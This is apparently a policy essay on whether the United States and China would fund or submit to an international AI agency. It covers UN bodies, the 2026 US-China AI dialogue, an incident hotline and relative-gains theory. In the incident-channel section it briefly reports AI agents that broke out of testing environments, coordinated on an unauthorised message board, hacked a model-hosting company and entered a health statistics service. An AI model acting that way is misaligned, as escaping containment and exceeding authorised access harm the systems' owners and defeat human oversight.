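# Would the United States and China underwrite an AI agency that constrains them?

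## What it would mean to underwrite an AI agency

An international AI agency is a proposed body with some authority over how countries and companies develop advanced artificial intelligence. No such agency existed in December 2026. Governments had set up forums to discuss AI and networks to compare testing methods, but no international body could enter a laboratory uninvited or order a company to stop. Whether one ever could depends largely on the United States and China, because the companies that train the most capable systems are subject to their laws.

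Researchers and officials call those systems, and the programs that build them, frontier AI. The term covers the most capable systems at a given time. Training one means running a learning procedure over vast amounts of data, often for months, on specialised chips in data centers. The computing power this takes is called compute. Unlike intelligence, it can be counted. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, some 10,000 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, in a data center drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

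The size of these installations helps a regulator. They are hard to hide, and Belfield reckoned that international rules need concern only five to ten companies. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three firms worldwide, whereas each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters watch for weapons use has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He also said the case would weaken if developers learned to train leading models with far less compute, or to spread a run over many scattered sites, because an agency would then have much less to watch.

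Suppose every country except the United States and China founded an AI agency. It could hire inspectors, but they would have no right to enter a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia. It could write standards, but American and Chinese companies would follow them only when it suited them. Its members could refuse to let an untested model into their own markets, and the Netherlands could restrict exports from ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But these measures affect sales and future supplies. They would do little about a training run in a country that already has its chips, or about a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use.

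### Four things a state can give

Underwriting an institution means giving it what it needs to work. An AI agency would need money, access to laboratories and data centers, legal authority, and backing when somebody breaks a rule. A government can provide any one of these without the others, so a promise of "support" in a communiqué leaves largely unclear what it will provide.

Money looks like the easiest thing to give. An agency that tests models needs its own compute and engineers whom AI companies would gladly hire away. The UN's work on AI is a small example of how such an agency might be funded. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments,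 companies and foundations to donate. Tech Policy Press reported that the UN technology office with a central role in both had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding, which donors can stop giving.

Access means letting outsiders examine the models, the records of chip use or the buildings. It can exist without a legal duty to provide it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing frontier models but had not published it. A company that opens its model to testers on those terms may decline the next time. Companies can also offer access without their government's involvement. On 9 November 2026 the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the leaders of six countries in signing the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI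 safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which committed the signatories to independent third-party evaluation. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the three companies made their promise without any authority from their own government.

An agency with legal authority can require cooperation that would otherwise be voluntary. That authority comes from a treaty that states ratify, usually together with domestic laws that bind their companies, but exceptions can weaken it considerably. A government could ratify the treaty, pay its dues, and then exempt its best data centers by declaring them military sites. UN members wrote a similar exception into the resolution that founded the panel and the dialogue. It limits both to the non-military domain, although a hospital and an army can use the same model.

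A state that underwrites an AI agency has to act on that commitment only when something goes wrong. The agency has no army and makes no chips, so when its inspectors report a breach, some state has to respond. Belfield proposed barring a country from importing advanced chips if the agency had not certified its AI rules. Only the states that control the chip supply could enforce this ban, and they would have to enforce it against friends as well as rivals. The scheme could not easily deal with a breach by one of those states.

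### The ladder of constraint

Two measures of a state's commitment are what it contributes to the agency and how far the agency can reach into the state's own program. A country that helps create and sustain an institution is its sponsor whether or not the rules bind it, but sponsorship requires little commitment when the rules bind nobody. An agency's possible powers can be ranked in five levels.

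| Rung | A plain example | What a sponsor gives up over its own program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forum | Ministers and scientists meet once a year and publish a summary | Nothing |
| 2. Incident hotline | One government warns another that an AI agent has escaped a test and is loose in foreign networks | The option of keeping quiet about an accident |
| 3. Common testing standards | Laboratories in several countries run the same test for help with biological weapons and report results in one format | Some convenience; its own officials still judge the results |
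| 4. Inspection | Foreign inspectors compare a data center's chip records with what its owner declared | The ability to keep outsiders out, and to break a promise unseen |
| 5. Power to halt or license training | A developer needs approval before it starts a run above a set size | The decision itself |

A sponsor first loses freedom over its own program at inspection, the fourth rung. Below that, it keeps every important decision. It can attend a forum and ignore the summary, and it chooses which accidents to report. Common testing standards are the debatable case, since a treaty could require tests before a company releases a model, and that would formally bind a state that signed. But the state's own officials would run the tests and choose which results to share with other countries. Once inspectors can enter, a government is no longer the only judge of its own conduct, even if it goes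 on training whatever it likes.

A government's enthusiasm for the lower rungs is therefore weak evidence about whether it would accept the upper ones. For example, hosting a forum every year does not show whether a government would admit an inspector.

Inspection can begin without site visits. Belfield sketched a path in which developers first notify their government of a planned training run, and the owners of the largest data centers file anonymised reports of how they use their chips. Auditors might then send cryptographic challenges to chips picked at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. Site visits come later, to check that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that the reports match what is in the building.

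The fifth and top rung includes two designs, which differ in who can approve or halt a training run. Belfield's proposal gives that power to national regulators. An international agency would harmonise and monitor their work, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An American regulator would still license American runs, and the agency would judge the regulator. In the second design, the agency would issue the licenses itself, which asks far more of a great power because the agency's sponsors would no longer make the final decision.

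### Where existing and proposed bodies stand

The two UN bodies are on the lowest rung, as their founders intended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research once a year in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year as a "platform to discuss". The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of both at its session that opens in September 2027.

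Within those limits the panel has worked quickly, producing its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 in three months. The report covered seven areas, from the trajectory of the science to child safety. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the panel's two chairs, said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI panel's designers kept governments at a distance, which protects the science and speeds it up but also means that no government has endorsed the findings.

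The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva that same month and ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance, in the words of Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The two chairs published an 18-page summary in September. Their successors are to look for common understandings on priorities at the next session, in New York in May 2027. The NYU Center on International Cooperation points out in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including everyone gives a forum legitimacy but also makes it hard for the forum to agree on anything of substance.

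The United States opposed even this mild body. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the following February the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China voted in favour, Newsday reported. It risked little by doing so, since the panel has no power over Chinese laboratories.

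National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, come closer to the third rung. Ten of them belong to a network founded in 2024, which completed its first shared guidance on testing in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. The network includes the United States but not China. Its guidance is advisory, and each institute belongs to its own government. According to *AP sources* (2026), a report carried by PBS News in November 2026, staff at the American testing center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. A foreign government asked to trust the center's results would therefore want to know who else had influenced them.

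The Paris declaration belongs on the third rung too. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They left it to national authorities to set and oversee safety standards.

A group of mostly middle-sized powers proposed a more ambitious plan. On 21 September 2026, the leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries had signed, but not the United States or China. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and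 share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" a body that would write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once a model's abilities passed a certain threshold.

Setting standards belongs on the third rung. Verification, or checking that parties keep an agreement, could put the institution on the fourth, though "enable" might mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors. States would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but nobody could order the developer to stop, so the proposal does not reach the fifth rung. The leaders named no budget, no right of entry and no penalty, so they had not yet offered the institution any of the four things it would need.

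UN Secretary-General António Guterres likewise told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, and work toward a framework with independent oversight, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Other proposals include one from OpenAI and an organisation put forward by China. But the United States does not support the UN panel, China is not part of the testing network, and neither government has signed the Paris declaration or the September call.

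Views differ on whether the two powers would underwrite anything on the fourth rung or above. One view is that neither will accept limits on its own program while it thinks it can win. Another is that the leading country gains by sponsoring an agency, because it can shape the rules while it is strongest. A more hopeful view is that the shared danger of uncontrolled AI could make the two countries joint guarantors, rivals who together uphold an arrangement that binds them both. Others expect them to back a third-party regime, an agency whose main limits fall on everyone else.

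These positions differ on four questions. How large is the leader's lead, and does the leader expect it to last? Would inspection reveal secrets worth more than the agreement? Could Washington trade its export controls on advanced chips and chip-making machines for Chinese participation? Would later governments keep funding the agency and honor their predecessors' promises?

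## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier, at a summit in California. Over the next two and a half years the two governments added a pledge about nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue and a plan to warn each other of accidents. Most of these commitments are a sentence or two long, so their exact wording matters.

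### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In Geneva, the American delegation, from the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to talk about the dangers of advanced systems and raised what it called misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry official in charge of relations with North America, protested American restrictions on technology and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

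American officials had said beforehand that those restrictions were not up for negotiation. China therefore had nothing to gain on the subject it cared about most, and little reason to be forthcoming on what the Americans cared about. The Geneva meeting, a forum and so the lowest rung of the ladder, ended without a joint statement. Officials discussed a second round when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing that August, but it had not taken place by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

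The Lima statement had more content. After Biden and Xi met there on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time China had joined the United States in affirming this. The Biden administration gave up nothing new, since it had already adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022.

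The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still watch for incoming missiles, rank targets or recommend a response to the person who decides. Neither side can check that the other complies, because that would mean examining the systems a president uses to give a nuclear order, which are among a state's best-kept secrets.

The Lima commitment is hard to place on a ladder of agency powers. The two leaders accepted a limit on their own conduct, which attending a forum does not require. But they created no institution to monitor compliance, and each government remained the only judge of its own.

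### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, recorded the main political result, which was that the two presidents would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Most of its title was about deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Diplomats can cite the wording about stability when proposing talks on AI, but it doesn't oblige either country to do anything about AI.

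The AI commitments came in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Officials prepared for the summit at a meeting the weekend before, where US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the AI exchanges as part of consultations on the economy and trade. So the officials bargaining over tariffs and farm purchases were also handling AI. That probably helped get AI onto a busy summit's agenda, but it could also mean that a trade dispute stops the AI talks.

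Each government published its own account of the result. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted a passage from each, and the two are very similar.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
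| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Accidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Both governments promised only to exchange views, not to reach conclusions or to change anything as a result. Both wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the pre-summit talks, or something like them, as the first.

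The most visible difference is the name used for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, although researchers usually keep it for systems far more capable than people. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use the term, Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". If Trump means the same thing by both terms, the difference has no practical effect, but it would matter once the two governments had to list which systems the dialogue covers. It is also a small reason not to rely on one government's account of what both have agreed.

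On 28 September Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthrough in these steps and described China's one-page statement as light on details. But it quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level and military contacts as an effort to make the new stability "more durable and institutionalized". Wang's point has some force, because a dialogue with a name and a date is easier to resume than the Geneva talks were, and officials below the president can keep it going.

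### What the incident channel would have to do

The channel is the two governments' most concrete agreement, and it belongs on the second rung, the incident hotline. Two accidents that summer illustrate its purpose. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described the incident, citing a brief by the UN's scientific panel. In June, another OpenAI agent had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service.

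One victim was an American company and the other was a government service in Australia, an American ally. If such an agent had instead got into a Chinese ministry's servers, Chinese defenders would have seen a skilled intrusion by an American system and might well have taken it for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning from Washington, with enough technical detail for the Chinese to stop the agent, could keep an accident from turning into a confrontation.

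For that to work, officials on both sides would need to know what counts as an incident, who will answer on the other side and what happens next. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that the governments had made none of this public. The article cited Christopher LaRoche, who had written in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, thought the two countries might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even those.

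Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The American and Soviet governments defined that link in much more detail. In 1963, in the memorandum that created it, they specified the terminals, the cable route and the teleprinters. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of certain events, including an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

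A comparable list for AI would be harder to write. A possible nuclear detonation is rare and unmistakably serious, whereas AI agents misbehave in small ways all the time. A low reporting threshold would overwhelm officials with reports of agents straying slightly outside their instructions, while a high one might delay reports until the damage was done.

A hotline between governments also depends on companies telling their own governments about incidents in time. Information Age reported that in the Australian case, the agent entered the service in June but the government heard about it only in September. If the service had been Chinese, the American official running the hotline might have had nothing to send for three months.

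A line between the two governments also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That call was on a military line during a public quarrel, and a warning about a rogue AI agent would be more useful to the recipient. Still, the refusal shows that a line can fail when it is most needed.

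The September texts do not require either government to report incidents over the hotline, so each can decide case by case whether to use it. A government whose company has lost control of an agent may prefer to stay silent, because a warning would admit the failure and might show the rival what the agent can do. As announced, the hotline therefore places almost no constraint on either government. It could become more valuable if they later agreed on thresholds for reporting.

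### Shenzhen, and whether the dialogue met

Bessent described what he expected from the next exchange on 10 November, in a speech in New York. He wanted the two sides to set up the alert channel and compare best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the nearest either government has come to the third rung, common testing standards. It is still some way short of it, because officials who exchange best practices learn how the other side tests its models without agreeing to run the same tests or share the results. This was also the American agenda, and EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list testing.

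According to the same Straits Times report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he feared losing America's lead. The agenda his Treasury Secretary was preparing therefore went somewhat further than Trump had.

By 17 November neither government had announced a date for the exchange. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during a summit of Pacific economies. They discussed superintelligence, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so both governments may regard it as the promised November exchange. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session that month.

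The leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The origin of the phrase is unclear. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump had spoken of "joint guardrails" without giving details. A guardrail could be a ban on a certain use of AI, a test before release or a promise to be careful, so the term cannot be placed on the ladder until someone defines it.

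Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would map out an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability". At the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

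Bessent announced the other result on 20 November, after returning to Washington. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans in military decisions that involve AI, and he ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, shows that his wording varied. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same answer he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

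The first promise would bar a drone from choosing its own target. The second and third would allow this if a person had approved the larger operation, and they leave each army to decide which operations are major. "Involved" is also weaker than "control" in the Lima statement, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still involved.

Voice of America reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so the question cannot be settled by reading the text. The understanding covers far more military activity than the Lima pledge does, but it is much less secure. At Lima both governments put the same commitment in writing, whereas here an American official described on television what the two presidents had said to each other. The account may still be true, and it is consistent with what Xi said about human control. But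 there is no text for a later American administration to honour or for China to deny.

Statements from both governments also give reason to doubt that either army would let such a promise slow it down. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an irreversible trend while asking for responsible use, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Bessent presented the understanding as something that competition between the two countries would not affect. The understanding is on the same rung of the ladder as Lima, as a limit on conduct that no outsider can check.

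Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The two positions at the United Nations

With each other, the two governments have been fairly cooperative. They diverge when other countries are in the room.

In 2024, the United States and China backed each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution, adopted in March, was on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, adopted in July, was on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution was binding, and neither covered military AI. The American position hardened under Trump. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

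Trump did offer the UN an AI system that week to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, but the proposal would not have let anyone check on AI itself.

A year later, on 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. The day before, 20 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a standard-setting body. Three days after the speech, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel with China. Trump evidently saw no contradiction, and there may be none, since a president can value a direct channel to his main rival and still refuse to be accountable to 190 other states.

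The Security Council met on 23 September, between the speech and the announcement, for its first session specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, had called the meeting. It argued that AI spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

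Kratsios replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a line that the Center on International Cooperation quoted. The word "drift" suggests he was objecting to the possibility that talks might gradually turn into authority over American companies, and not to the talks themselves, since his government was about to agree to a dialogue with China. Many advocates of an AI agency hope to build one in this gradual way, with governments starting with a forum and a testing standard and letting inspection follow. If American officials think the early steps lead to the later ones, they may refuse even harmless steps. That would also help to explain why the United States voted against the members of a scientific panel with no power over anybody.

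China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite side and backed international cooperation, as Chinese officials had for years. In 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu welcomed the UN's panel and dialogue as "important platforms" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework.

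Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which Chinese diplomats still cite, supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. That is more than the Trump administration has been willing to consider. But the initiative does not mention inspecting laboratories or data centers, and it strongly emphasizes national sovereignty.

Fu told the Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and he opposed imposing one group's rules on others, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). He was criticizing the United States and its allies, but a Chinese official could use the same argument to turn away an inspector whose rules China disliked.

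There is no clear evidence that China has ever endorsed a body able to inspect its own AI laboratories. It does not object to all foreign inspectors, since it admits them to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But its general support for the UN is not consent to inspection. As long as the United States opposes any such body, China can also praise the idea without conceding anything or deciding what it would allow. Its reply to a serious American offer would be much more informative.

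Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, made the boldest request at the Council. He asked for systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier AI and verify that others were keeping their commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and for fast reporting of incidents. Verification would take an agency to the fourth rung, and neither government has gone that far.

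In Shenzhen, Trump again rejected global regulation of AI and Xi again called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two countries have made almost the same commitments, although their speeches suggest that China is willing and the United States is not. Both have accepted a forum and the outline of a hotline, and both have made promises about human control that the other cannot check. Only Washington has raised the exchange of testing practices, and neither has offered to admit foreign inspectors.

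The United States and China have so far shown willingness to take only the least demanding steps. Governments seldom begin with inspections, so this short record is consistent with either a slow start or a refusal.

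## The argument that neither power will accept limits while it thinks it can win

On 26 September 2026, the day after the White House announced its AI dialogue with China, Donald Trump told reporters why he did not want to go much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as Reuters reported in *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). He said he would "rather not integrate" the two countries' efforts because the United States was ahead by a lot. He didn't define integration, but admitting foreign inspectors to American data centers would surely count as opening up.

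Sceptics about an AI agency think that almost any president in Trump's position would reason this way. A country has little reason to accept a limit if it believes it is winning, or if the limit would keep it behind. If the sceptics are right, the two governments have stopped at a forum and a hotline because they do not intend to agree to anything stronger.

### The leader's refusal

Trump had already given a shorter version of the argument. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. In Ireland the next day, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", a remark that Reuters quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). He also argued that winning would itself help address the technology's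 risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Someone who believes this will think a limit would make the United States less safe as well as less powerful, which leaves very little to negotiate about.

He had used the lead as a reason against a much weaker measure at home, a voluntary program in which the government tests powerful new models before their release. He was due to sign an order creating the program with a 90-day period for testing before release, but cancelled hours before the ceremony. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quoted his explanation, which began "We're leading China". Two weeks later, in June, he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

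That same month, however, the White House barred two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). So the administration will hold back a leading American company when it sees a danger, but it objects to letting anyone else make that decision, above all China. On 29 September Trump said that governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

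Other American politicians share this view. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium or heavy regulation would mean "we'll lose the race to China". Even Amodei, in proposing a global slowdown, made it a condition that the United States and its allies keep their advantage, at least in the near term, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). He also wanted strict verification, in case the United States restrained itself and China did not.

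### The follower's refusal

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the slowdown debate by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The English wording sounds like a dismissal of the safety warnings, but the Chinese is less clear. According to Sputnik's *中國外交部：散播各種威脅敘事只會干擾人工智能全球治理進程* (2026), Guo spoke of people spreading "threat narratives" after a reporter asked him about both the calls to slow down and a claim that Chinese strength in AI could endanger American security. He may have been objecting mainly to that claim.

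The state-backed Chinese newspaper Global Times was blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI development. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, quoted the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants "everyone else to slow down". Ma thought Trump and the AI companies wanted the same thing, although Trump rejected a slowdown and the companies asked for one.

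A state-backed newspaper has its own reasons to print this, and its commentators do not set policy. But people outside state media share the suspicion. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer ones. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called the essay an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead", according to Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

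The essay also gave Chinese officials good reason to conclude that this slowdown was designed to keep China second. Besides making the lead a condition, Amodei called for tighter controls on chip exports and other measures against Chinese laboratories. He wrote that, if done well, these would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

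China's stated principles also support this argument. In September 2025 Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that governance must ensure "the rights of all countries to develop AI", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). That would be hard to reconcile with a ceiling on AI that China reached after the United States, or never reached. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint in 1946 about the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have stopped the Soviets from building a bomb while the United States still had some.

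China may still be willing to discuss safety. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". The sceptic accepts this and claims only that China will not agree to stay behind the United States.

### Why a deal that helps both sides can still fail

The political scientist Joseph Grieco gave this reasoning a general form in 1988, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. Other scholars had argued that states could cooperate when a deal left each of them better off, provided they could detect and punish cheating. Grieco replied that a state also cares who gets more out of the deal, because a rival can later turn its larger share into power. What a state gains compared with a rival is its relative gain. Grieco wrote the idea as a formula:

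U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from a deal, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose the United States would gain 3 from an agreement and China would gain 5. If k is 0.5, the American government values the deal at 3 − (0.5 × 2), or 2, and signs. If k is 2, it values the deal at 3 − (2 × 2), or −1, and refuses, even though it would have gained 3.

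Grieco expected k to be higher between long-standing adversaries than between allies, higher in security than in trade, and higher when a state could easily convert its gains into power. Competition between the United States and China over frontier AI meets all three conditions.

If both governments have a high k, only a nearly even deal will satisfy them, and they would disagree about what counts as even. Under a single ceiling on the size of training runs, for example, American companies would reach the limit first and then wait while Chinese companies caught up, even though the rule looks fair. A freeze at today's levels would avoid that, but it would preserve the gap, which is what China objects to. A negotiator could propose a compromise, such as a ceiling that rises on a schedule, but every version would either widen or narrow the gap.

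John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, drew a harsher conclusion in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power among their strongest members and have little independent effect on what those members do. If he is right, the two powers might underwrite an AI agency, but only one that changed nothing important between them. He also stressed the danger of cheating in military matters, where the victim may not have time to recover.

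This argument may not hold for every rivalry. Robert Powell showed in 1991 that relative gains stop a deal only if the state that gets ahead could profitably use its advantage, in his model by going to war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either could fall some way behind in AI and still deter an attack. The sceptic therefore has to assume that an AI lead could do something earlier technological leads could not, such as disable a rival's nuclear forces or give the leader a permanent economic advantage. The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" depends on this assumption. It may be false, but the deal would still fail if Washington and Beijing believed it.

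### The commitment problem

Even a fair division of the gains would not be enough if one side could not trust the other to keep to it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. Part of his answer was the commitment problem, in which both sides would like a deal now, but one will later have the reason and the power to break it, and no higher authority can stop it.

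Fearon thought this was especially likely when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power. One of his examples was Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland and other territory, which he considered important to the defence of Leningrad. The Finns might have given up the islands to avoid a war, but they feared that Stalin would use his stronger position to demand more. They refused, and the Soviet Union invaded.

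AI capability is also a source of future bargaining power. Suppose that in 2027 the two countries agree to cap the size of training runs, with the United States six months ahead. The cap covers only compute, so companies can still invent better methods and use the models they already have. American researchers have better models to help them, so they pull further ahead. By 2029 their systems can break into most Chinese networks, and Chinese systems can't do the same to American ones. Washington then announces new terms for the agreement, with monthly inspections for Chinese data centers and none for American ones.

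China can refuse, but by 2029 it faces a stronger opponent than it did in 2027 and has spent two years holding back. Chinese officials who foresee this will turn down the original agreement. The American president of 2027 may sincerely intend to keep the deal and still be unable to reassure them, because nothing he signs can remove the temptation he or his successor will face in 2029.

The roles could also be reversed, with China accepting the cap, using the pause to catch up, and leaving once it had drawn level. That is close to what Amodei fears. Inspectors would help in his case because they could catch a country training in secret, but not in 2029, because the United States would be demanding new terms openly.

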